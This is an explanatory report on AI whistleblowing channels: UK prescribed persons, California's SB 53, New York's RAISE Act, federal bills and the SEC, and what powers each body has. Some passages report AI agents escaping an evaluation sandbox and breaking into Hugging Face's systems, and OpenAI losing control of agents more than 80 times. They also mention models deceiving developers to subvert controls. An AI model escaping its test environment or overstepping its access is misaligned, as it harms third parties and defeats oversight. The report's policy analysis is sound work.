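# Who receives whistleblower reports about frontier AI developers, and what powers they have

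## The steps between an insider's report and an official decision

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who works inside an organisation. In AI, the term usually refers to reports by employees and contractors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These people often know things about a model's abilities and safeguards that nobody outside the company knows. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of recipient for their reports: the employer, government bodies, and the public, including the press.

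A receiving body is any public or private office that takes an insider's report. Some receiving bodies can demand a company's internal records or take it to court, while others can only read the report and pass it on. A worker choosing where to send a report is therefore also choosing, perhaps without knowing it, what the recipient can do about it.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made it a public question where AI workers should take their warnings. Eleven came from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. Until then, OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or lose their vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026)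 reports that one signatory of the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to make this promise. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

The Right to Warn letter called on AI companies to stop using agreements to block criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators, and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". The signatories accepted that once an adequate process existed, workers should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted workers to stay free to tell the public, without releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The letter doesn't specify who the independent organisation would be or whether it would have any power over a developer. The signatories also wrote that there was no effective government oversight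 of these companies, so it was unclear what regulators could have done with a report.

### From receipt to feedback

British practice is a usable model for these steps. A worker in Great Britain can report to a "prescribed person", an official or body on a government list, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for financial crime. The government's April 2026 guidance for these bodies, *Whistleblowing*, covers six steps a report may go through: a check that the matter is within the body's remit, a follow-up call, referral elsewhere, investigation, recommendations to the employer and enforcement. Acknowledgement at the start and feedback at the end bring the total to eight.

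The first step is receiving the report, and many reports probably never get that far. The worker may not know that a channel exists, or may think a confidentiality agreement forbids using it. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey answer from an AI employee who didn't know of any government channel and thought a confidentiality agreement would forbid using one.

The receiving body should then acknowledge the report and set up a way to ask the reporter questions. The British guidance sets no deadline for this. A reporter who hears nothing cannot tell whether the message was lost or the office is slow, and staff who later need more detail cannot get it from an anonymous reporter who left no return address.

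Staff next sort the reports, separating warnings of danger from workplace grievances and customer complaints, and urgent matters from the rest. Receipt, acknowledgement and sorting make up intake, the work that precedes any investigation. A misreading at this stage can end a report, since a generalist may mistake a short account of a failed safety test for a quarrel between colleagues about method. Under the *Whistleblowing* guidance, only an employment tribunal can finally determine whether a complaint counts as whistleblowing, and staff should generally take any concern about potential wrongdoing seriously. This is a sensible safeguard against dismissing a warning on a technicality.

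In the check of legal authority, the body determines whether its remit covers this company and this kind of danger. If it does not, the report stops there or is referred to a body whose remit does. Referral can fail because no such body exists, confidentiality rules prevent the first office from sharing what it holds, or the second office puts the report at the back of its queue. The *Appendices A to K* to a 2025 review of the British system list a central body and freer sharing of information between prescribed persons among the proposals for reform.

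Fact-finding can range from one phone call to a large investigation. It ends early when the company declines to answer and the body cannot compel it to, or when the staff cannot interpret what they receive. Someone then has to decide whether to close the case, recommend a change, order one, or go to court. A report is not guaranteed to reach this point. The National Audit Office's *The role of prescribed persons* (2015) found that the British legislation did not specify what the role involved and that prescribed persons did not have to investigate every concern. The *Appendices A to K* also propose a requirement to investigate.

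Feedback helps a worker decide whether to take a report to another office. Without it, they may keep waiting on an office that has already closed the case for lack of authority. The British guidance provides for feedback to the public instead. Most prescribed persons must publish a yearly count of the disclosures they received and of those on which they decided to take further action. Further action includes referrals to another body and decisions to act that the body had not yet carried out by the end of the year, so an office could report a high rate of action just by referring disclosures elsewhere. The yearly report must also leave out anything that could identify the employer, so an outsider cannot follow a single warning from start to finish.

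### What a receiving body can do

The later steps depend on the receiving body's legal powers, which the table sets out from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it allows | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Read and keep the report | Nobody outside the office need ever learn of it |
| Refer | Send the report to a body with more authority | The other body may decline it |
| Question voluntarily | Ask the developer and its staff for their account | They may refuse, or answer selectively |
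| Compel documents | Demand test results, internal messages and other records | Records hold only what someone wrote down |
| Inspect or test a model | Check the danger directly | The work takes skilled staff, computing power and access |
| Order a change or a halt | Require a safeguard, or stop training or release | A court may lift the order |
| Fine | Impose a money penalty, or ask a court for one | A rich company can pay and carry on |
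| Prosecute | Seek a criminal conviction | There must be a crime, and proof of it to the criminal standard |

A referral-only body can receive reports and refer them elsewhere, and may also ask questions that people are free not to answer. The power to compel documents and all the powers listed after it in the table are enforcement powers.

Offices differ in which of these steps they can carry out. The UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test advanced models, but it is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General brings any action for penalties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's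 Attorney General, by contrast, has opened a portal for AI workers and can sue based on reports submitted there, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

Safety reports often concern something that has not happened yet. In those cases the power to order a halt matters more than the power to fine or prosecute, which mostly applies to past events. The Frontier Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when faced with an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. It was still a proposal in September, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described it.

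The proof required to order a halt matters as much as whether the government has the power to order one. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, attacks a leaked draft bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly promoting. On his account, the commerce secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to a single federal court in Washington. The case would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would owe the government no deference, and an order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin is hostile to the draft, and companies have a legitimate interest in not having training stopped on a rumour. Still, if his description is right, an insider's report could prompt such a case but would hardly be enough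 to win it. The government would quickly need documents and test results to support the report.

### Protecting the reporter and acting on the report

Much of the debate about AI whistleblowers concerns retaliation. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish a worker for making. If the employer retaliates anyway, the worker can sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get the old job back. These protections do not address the danger that the worker reported.

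Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the leading federal proposal in the United States, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or a superior in the company. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if no final decision came within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. But the Labor Department would examine the dismissal, not the AI model, and the bill would not require any of the listed recipients to acknowledge a report, investigate it or reply. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

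In American aviation, separate agencies handle retaliation and safety. Wilson and colleagues describe how an airline or aircraft worker who suffers retaliation has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates the safety problem and can impose sanctions. Retaliation cases can be slow; the inquiry prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years, and three more passed before his deposition. But the FAA can investigate the safety problem without waiting for the retaliation case to end.

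For frontier AI, the United States has no federal counterpart to the aviation regulator. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested that handling information properly once government has it may matter even more than protection from retaliation. They expected that, by default, there would be no clear chain of command for processing a warning or getting it to decision-makers, and they proposed a secure government hotline or office. That seems right, although protection still matters because frightened workers send fewer reports. A law that protects them would probably bring more warnings to Washington, but someone there would still need the duty and the means to examine them.

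### Why AI safety reports are harder to handle

The danger an insider reports may be grave even if nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, the model provides extremely effective help in making biological weapons. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of legal violations, so it would not protect an employee who warned the government unless the release broke some law or regulation. SB 53 narrows this gap only for risks above a catastrophic threshold.

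Other laws use a broader test, protecting workers who reasonably or in good faith believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act applies this test to government employees, and Illinois law applies it to employees generally. The pending federal bill uses the same phrase but covers a failure to respond appropriately to such a danger. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) counts that wording as a limitation, presumably because a worker might have to show reasonable grounds for believing both that the danger is real and that the company's response is inadequate.

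Reported conduct could also be judged against company policy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety policy may be clearly risky yet lawful. When an earlier draft of the report made the same point, Bullock and Arnold warned against making such a breach a condition of whistleblower protection, because companies could then reduce their exposure by writing weaker policies.

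A broader test helps the worker but does not give the office that receives the report any more authority. A prosecutor who learns of an alarming but lawful release cannot bring charges, and an office that can only file lawsuits needs a law to sue under. Many good warnings about AI safety are therefore likely to stop at the check of legal authority.

Judging whether a test result indicates danger can require close familiarity with the system, and Wilson and colleagues note that few qualified technical people work in government agencies. A body that receives a report might therefore have the right document without recognizing why it matters.

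That document may also contain trade secrets. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret "in confidence to a Federal, State, or local government official", or to an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That wording does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, so the worker who lacks protection from dismissal may also lack protection from a trade-secrets suit. Companies have a fair objection to protecting every disclosure. As the Institute for Law & AI observes, such a law would let a rival obtain a model's inner workings by hiring one employee, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. Wilson and colleagues think the worry may be overblown, since a finding of serious risk is not necessarily a trade secret and a worker can give it to the authorities in confidence.

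It is less clear whether the immunity covers reports to a private recipient. It covers disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", which might include disclosure through an intermediary, but a private safety organisation is not itself a government official. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that was investigating a security incident there. He wrote that OpenAI had told him orally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial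 Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The public statements don't settle who is right, but they show how easily a conversation about safety can become a dispute about confidentiality.

Finally, the harm may come before any product exists. In the July 2026 incident that METR investigated, an OpenAI system undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. That body would have had no released model to examine and no injured customers to interview, so it would have needed access to the company's internal records and systems before the evaluation began. Taking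 a month to sort a report about a test due in a week would have the same effect as deciding not to intervene.

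## State attorneys general and emergency offices in the United States

The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, so the offices that formally handle warnings about it are mostly state ones. California matters most because, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, about two-thirds of the 50 top AI companies are there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's SB 53 in September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The law uses a channel inside the company and two state offices. The Attorney General, California's chief lawyer, can take companies to court, and the Office of Emergency Services (OES) coordinates the state's response to disasters.

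### Who can report, and about what

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have heavier duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). The list has probably grown since then.

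SB 53 gives the strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI thinks it could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The law's two definitions of a critical safety incident, one for companies' reports to the state and one for whistleblowers, favour the broader reading. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts under the company definition only if it results in death or injury, while damage to property is enough under the whistleblower definition. An engineer who guards the weights against theft therefore has a decent argument for being covered, even if her employer would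 not have to report most thefts.

A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to be right. The law protects her if she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The press is not on the list. Luskin (2025) points out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

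Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations to any government or law enforcement agency. SB 53 widened the reach of that older protection by creating new violations to report. A large developer now breaks the law if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Releasing a model in breach of company policy used to be a standard example of risky but lawful conduct. It is now unlawful for these developers if the policy is part of the framework. Bullock and Arnold's worry that companies will write weaker policies still applies, because SB 53 prescribes the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer set the level of safety.

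In the earlier example, a company releases a model that gives effective help in making biological weapons. A biosecurity tester on the safety team can be protected for reporting the danger itself. A software engineer who sees the same results probably has to identify a violation, such as a commitment in the framework that the release would break. A contractor who ran the tests has neither protection unless a court treats her as an employee. LawAI observes that frontier companies often use contractors for such tests.

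A reported danger must amount to a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths falls short of this definition, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate events might too. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however large it is. A safety researcher who believes that criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals would therefore need to find a violation to report instead.

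These limits were added late in the drafting. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed a version that protected all employees and contractors of large developers. *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026) reports that internet freedom advocates now argue the law is too watered down to protect whistleblowers effectively. Legislators did lower the threshold for deaths, which was more than 100 in the July draft. But employees can't easily estimate deaths in advance, so the lower number helps them less than removing the restriction on which jobs are covered would.

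The job test covers people whose ordinary work includes writing down risks, so an employer could argue that a memo was routine work and not whistleblowing. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting such "duty speech" without heightened scrutiny. SB 53 has no clause on duty speech, but it lists managers among the recipients of protected reports, which suggests that an ordinary warning to one's boss should count.

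### The channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Updating an anonymous reporter requires some form of two-way contact, so the company can still reach someone who gives no contact details. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

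The quarterly briefing rule makes it harder for middle managers to hide a warning from the directors. But a report filed just after one briefing could take three months to reach them, and the company may release several models in that time. The law does not require the company to delay a release while it investigates.

LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who made an anonymous report through SB 53's internal channel, especially if only a few covered employees have access to it, and SB 53 does not forbid them from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch and is identified may therefore have used the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53.

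SB 53 does not specify who must run the reporting process. OpenAI, which published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, runs its channels through its legal team, Transformer reported. Those lawyers would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit or an investigation. This is a serious conflict of interest, although lawyers are also the people most likely to know that retaliation is illegal. Anthropic was about to publish its own policy when Transformer's article appeared in late 2025. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wanted to see whether Anthropic would commit to publishing statistics on how many reports it received and how it resolved them. OpenAI had not made that commitment and SB 53 does not require it, so employees have no official way to check whether earlier reports changed anything.

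If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once she shows that her report was a contributing factor, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can also order temporary relief, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The state's own fine for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI. SB 53's million-dollar penalty applies to violations of the transparency and incident-reporting rules, not to retaliation, though Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a legal summary for employers, mentions it alongside retaliation suits.

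### Two offices for two kinds of report

SB 53 sends companies' incident reports to OES and insiders' warnings about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General.

| | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers and members of the public | Covered employees, and other employees who suspect a violation |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents; large developers also send summaries of risk from internal use of models | Catastrophic risks and violations |
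| Duty to review | Yes for developers' incident reports; optional for the public's | None stated |
| Duty to reply | None stated | None stated |
| Referral | May send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies | The same |
| Penalties under SB 53 | None | May sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation |

A developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police or public safety agency. The statute does not name OES as the recipient of this 24-hour report, though summaries of the law often do, so OES could learn of an emergency later than another agency.

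Both deadlines run from discovery, which SB 53 does not define, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers. Starting the clock at discovery rewards poor monitoring, at least in theory, because a company that discovers an incident later can report it later. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

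OpenAI probably did not have to report that attack to OES under the state's main reporting duty, even though several hundred AI agents broke into another company. The duty covers four kinds of critical safety incident listed in SB 53. Two of them, theft of weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or injury, and none were reported. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, presumably requires harm close to the scale in the law's definition of such a risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. That might describe agents that broke out of a test environment, but the behaviour must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

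OES must read what developers send, but SB 53 does not let it demand documents, order a change or impose a fine, so for these reports it is a referral-only body. It must set up a way for companies to submit summaries of their risk assessments, but each company proposes its own schedule, and OES can make rules only to recognize equivalent federal standards. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, credit OES with more power than the text gives it. They think it can specify the details of the risk assessments, and so force companies to look for dangers they would otherwise leave to whistleblowers.

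The Attorney General has leverage mostly over large developers, because the penalty clause names only them, even though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Penalties could still be substantial if a court found many violations, and being sued by the state harms a developer in other ways.

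A worse effect of the division is that early warnings may reach OES late. LawAI notes that companies do not have to tell OES about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Most incidents become reportable only after harm, and companies send summaries of risk from internal use every three months or on another schedule they choose. An early, detailed warning will therefore usually have to come from an employee, and it goes to the Attorney General instead of OES, which plans for emergencies. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass the warning to OES the same day but doesn't require it.

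An employee could try to skip this step by using OES's portal, which accepts reports from the public. This would be risky, though the form doesn't make that obvious. OES is not among SB 53's protected recipients for a warning about catastrophic risk, so she would be protected only if she reasonably believed that the company had also broken a law.

### The older hotline

SB 53 lets covered employees use a telephone hotline that California's Labor Code already required the Attorney General to maintain, instead of creating a new intake office. The hotline takes calls about possible violations of state or federal statutes, rules or regulations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The Attorney General must refer each call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation.

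Referring callers to the appropriate authority works for an unpaid-wages complaint, because a labour agency can act on it. The appropriate authority is unclear for a warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen. OES cannot order the company to do anything, and LawAI finds no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General's office can sue the company, but its telephone line exists to refer callers elsewhere. Staff could refer the call to the Attorney General's own lawyers, at least when it suggests a violation of SB 53, but they would need to recognise the possible violation while on the phone.

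Under the Labor Code, the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, must keep the information from a call confidential during the initial review, including the caller's identity. SB 53 adds no similar duty for reports that reach the state in other ways, although it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. SB 53 lists risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security as factors to consider when the Attorney General sends a report to another part of government. It does not list the employee's confidentiality, which it mentions only in the rules for the annual summary.

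### When no law has been broken

LawAI claims that the Attorney General has "no clear mandate to intervene in the absence of a legal violation". Under SB 53 alone, that is correct. The Attorney General can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself grounds for a penalty, and the law does not require the Attorney General to investigate a warning.

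The Attorney General can also use older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. This was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which an insider might also have reported.

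These laws can apply without an AI-specific rule. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and because "unfair" is a separate ground from "unlawful", it may cover conduct that no other statute forbids. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta is asking for more than a fine: he wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. If the court grants it, the Attorney General will have something close to a power over safety practices that SB 53 does not grant.

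The case also shows how the power to compel information can add to a whistleblower's report. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and the complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An office limited to voluntary questions might never have learned of the undisclosed incidents. The state still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

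The money at stake may be modest, and the order about testing would probably matter more. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. But the court could count quite differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the state is also seeking restitution and the surrender of profits.

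LawAI's claim still looks right, though, for warnings about something that hasn't happened yet. The OpenAI suit followed an attack with an identifiable victim, and the state filed it about four months later. If an employee had reported the weak test environment in June, Bonta would have had no attack and perhaps no misleading statement to point to. He could have argued that the practice was unfair or threatened a nuisance, and a judge might have agreed, but he would have had to build a new legal theory in a few weeks. His case would have been even weaker if the company had been candid about the risk and had fully complied with a weak framework.

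### What California has built so far

At the start of 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had no official reporting system and gave only interim contact details on its website, according to Mondaq. It has since opened an online portal where the public and developers can submit incident reports in confidence, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers also use the portal to submit their internal-use summaries.

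The Attorney General's office has put more effort into staff than into forms. Ganz and Koch wrote that AI expertise barely existed in California's government, and that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. In February 2026 Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The aim was to strengthen in-house expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. At the time the office was investigating xAI over sexually explicit images made without people's consent. The November complaint, which describes agents escaping from a test environment, suggests that the office has since learned a good deal about cybersecurity evaluations, but it does not show whether the office could judge a disputed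 biology test.

Public figures on how well the channels work are not yet available. SB 53 requires annual reports from OES and the Attorney General beginning on 1 January 2027, so neither was due by the end of November 2026. The Attorney General's report will give anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The law doesn't require it to cover unreviewed reports or what happened after review. Britain's annual count of disclosures, by contrast, separates those on which an office decided to act.

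California may soon change the system. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency drew up with OES and outside experts. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

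The proposed shutdown power is the most obvious omission from SB 53. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then go to court to block it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under the leaked federal draft that Wiblin criticised, the government would have to win in court first. This difference matters for whistleblowers because their information will often be urgent and incomplete. After a shutdown, OES would have to investigate, which is a larger job than reading companies' reports.

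None of this is law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. An employee who reports before then can rely only on the SB 53 system and the general laws that back it up.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025 that appears to follow California's SB 53 more closely than the version legislators passed in June, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The Act gives developers much less time than SB 53 does to report incidents of critical harm. They must notify the state within 72 hours of discovery, and the Act sets up an oversight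 office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Orrick (2026). The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, can sue noncompliant developers for civil penalties.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act sent incident reports to the Attorney General and had its own ban on retaliation against employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. New York workers need a special rule less than Californians do, because the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects warnings about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. New York's older law looks better than California's on both who can report and how much harm they must fear, although a Bloomberg Government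 opinion article, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, calls California's law the high-water mark of state protection.

New York's reporting channel is also simpler, because reports go straight to James's office rather than through a hotline that must refer them elsewhere. In September 2026 she asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her portal, which they can use anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Besides the RAISE Act, Mondaq lists a state data-security law, the federal computer-hacking statute and James's broad civil authority as grounds she could use. As in California, she may receive reports of dangerous practices that she has no power to act on, because all of these grounds require a violation.

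On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that she was still looking for lawyers to staff it ten days later. New York therefore has a good place to send a report, but it will take some time before specialists are available to read it.

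A worker in San Francisco cannot simply choose New York's better protection. California's rules cover people employed under California law, and the Attorney General named in SB 53 is presumably California's, although Luskin finds that unclear. A San Francisco safety researcher who used James's portal to warn of a catastrophic risk, but had no violation to report, might have no protection under either state's law. She would be safer getting legal advice before sending anything.

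Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring groups it with the California and New York laws as a de facto national standard for safety disclosure and incident reporting. The state's general whistleblower law already covers warnings of danger, so an Illinois worker does not have to show that her employer violated SB 315 to be protected. In many other states, general whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and an AI worker there would have roughly the same protection as an ordinary Californian engineer had before SB 53.

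State enforcement also depends on who holds office. Thirteen new attorneys general will start work in January 2027, according to Legal 500, and their interest in AI will vary. Congress could also override the state laws. To prevent this, nearly half of the country's attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026, asking for federal regulation that leaves those laws in place (Steele, 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*).

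## Federal prosecutors, the securities regulator and Congress

Federal bodies have stronger powers over frontier developers than the state offices do, but most can use them only on a narrow subject. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments, can punish a company for misleading investors. The Justice Department can prosecute crimes and sue to recover federal money obtained by fraud. Congress can investigate almost anything but cannot order a company to stop a training run. An employee who wants to report a dangerous model has to work out which part of the warning, if any, falls within one of these bodies' powers.

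### From a tip to an award at the SEC

Anyone can send the SEC a tip through its website, including people who have never worked for the company they are reporting. This is useful in AI, where outsiders do much of the serious testing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years, while the pending AI bills would protect only people the company pays. Tipsters can stay anonymous, but must then file through a lawyer to be eligible for an award.

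Staff in the SEC's enforcement division read the tips and pass promising ones to investigators, who can ask for documents and interviews. Once the SEC has approved a formal investigation, the investigators can issue subpoenas. A case may end in a settlement, a hearing inside the agency or a federal lawsuit. The SEC can seek fines, make a company give up its profits from a violation, and have executives barred from running public companies. It cannot bring criminal charges, so it refers evidence of crimes to the Justice Department.

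The SEC pays whistleblower awards at the end of the process, often years after the tip. If a case produces more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC posts a notice and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply. Someone who volunteered original information that led to the case is entitled to between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, so there may be no award if the company never pays its fine.

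In fiscal 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. The ratio of recipients to tips, about 0.2 percent, is a poor measure of how many tips were useful, because more than 14,000 of the tips came from two people and most of the awards were for tips from earlier years. Also, a tip normally earns nothing if it leads to a $900,000 fine or prompts a company to correct a misleading statement before the SEC brings a case.

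Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, report that the SEC's award programme has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since it began in 2012, an average of about $5 million each. They argue that if insiders are this valuable in a well-understood and thoroughly regulated industry, AI regulators will need them too. The awards suggest that insiders have helped the SEC win large cases. They are weaker evidence that insiders help prevent harm, because a good safety warning might avert the harm and leave nobody to fine.

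### When a safety problem becomes a securities matter

Securities law prohibits companies that sell shares, whether private or listed, from misleading investors about things that matter to their decisions. If a developer's tests showed that a model gives effective help in making biological weapons, but the company told investors that the model had passed every safety test, an employee could report the false statement to the SEC. If the company had told investors the truth, the SEC would probably have no case, because securities law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

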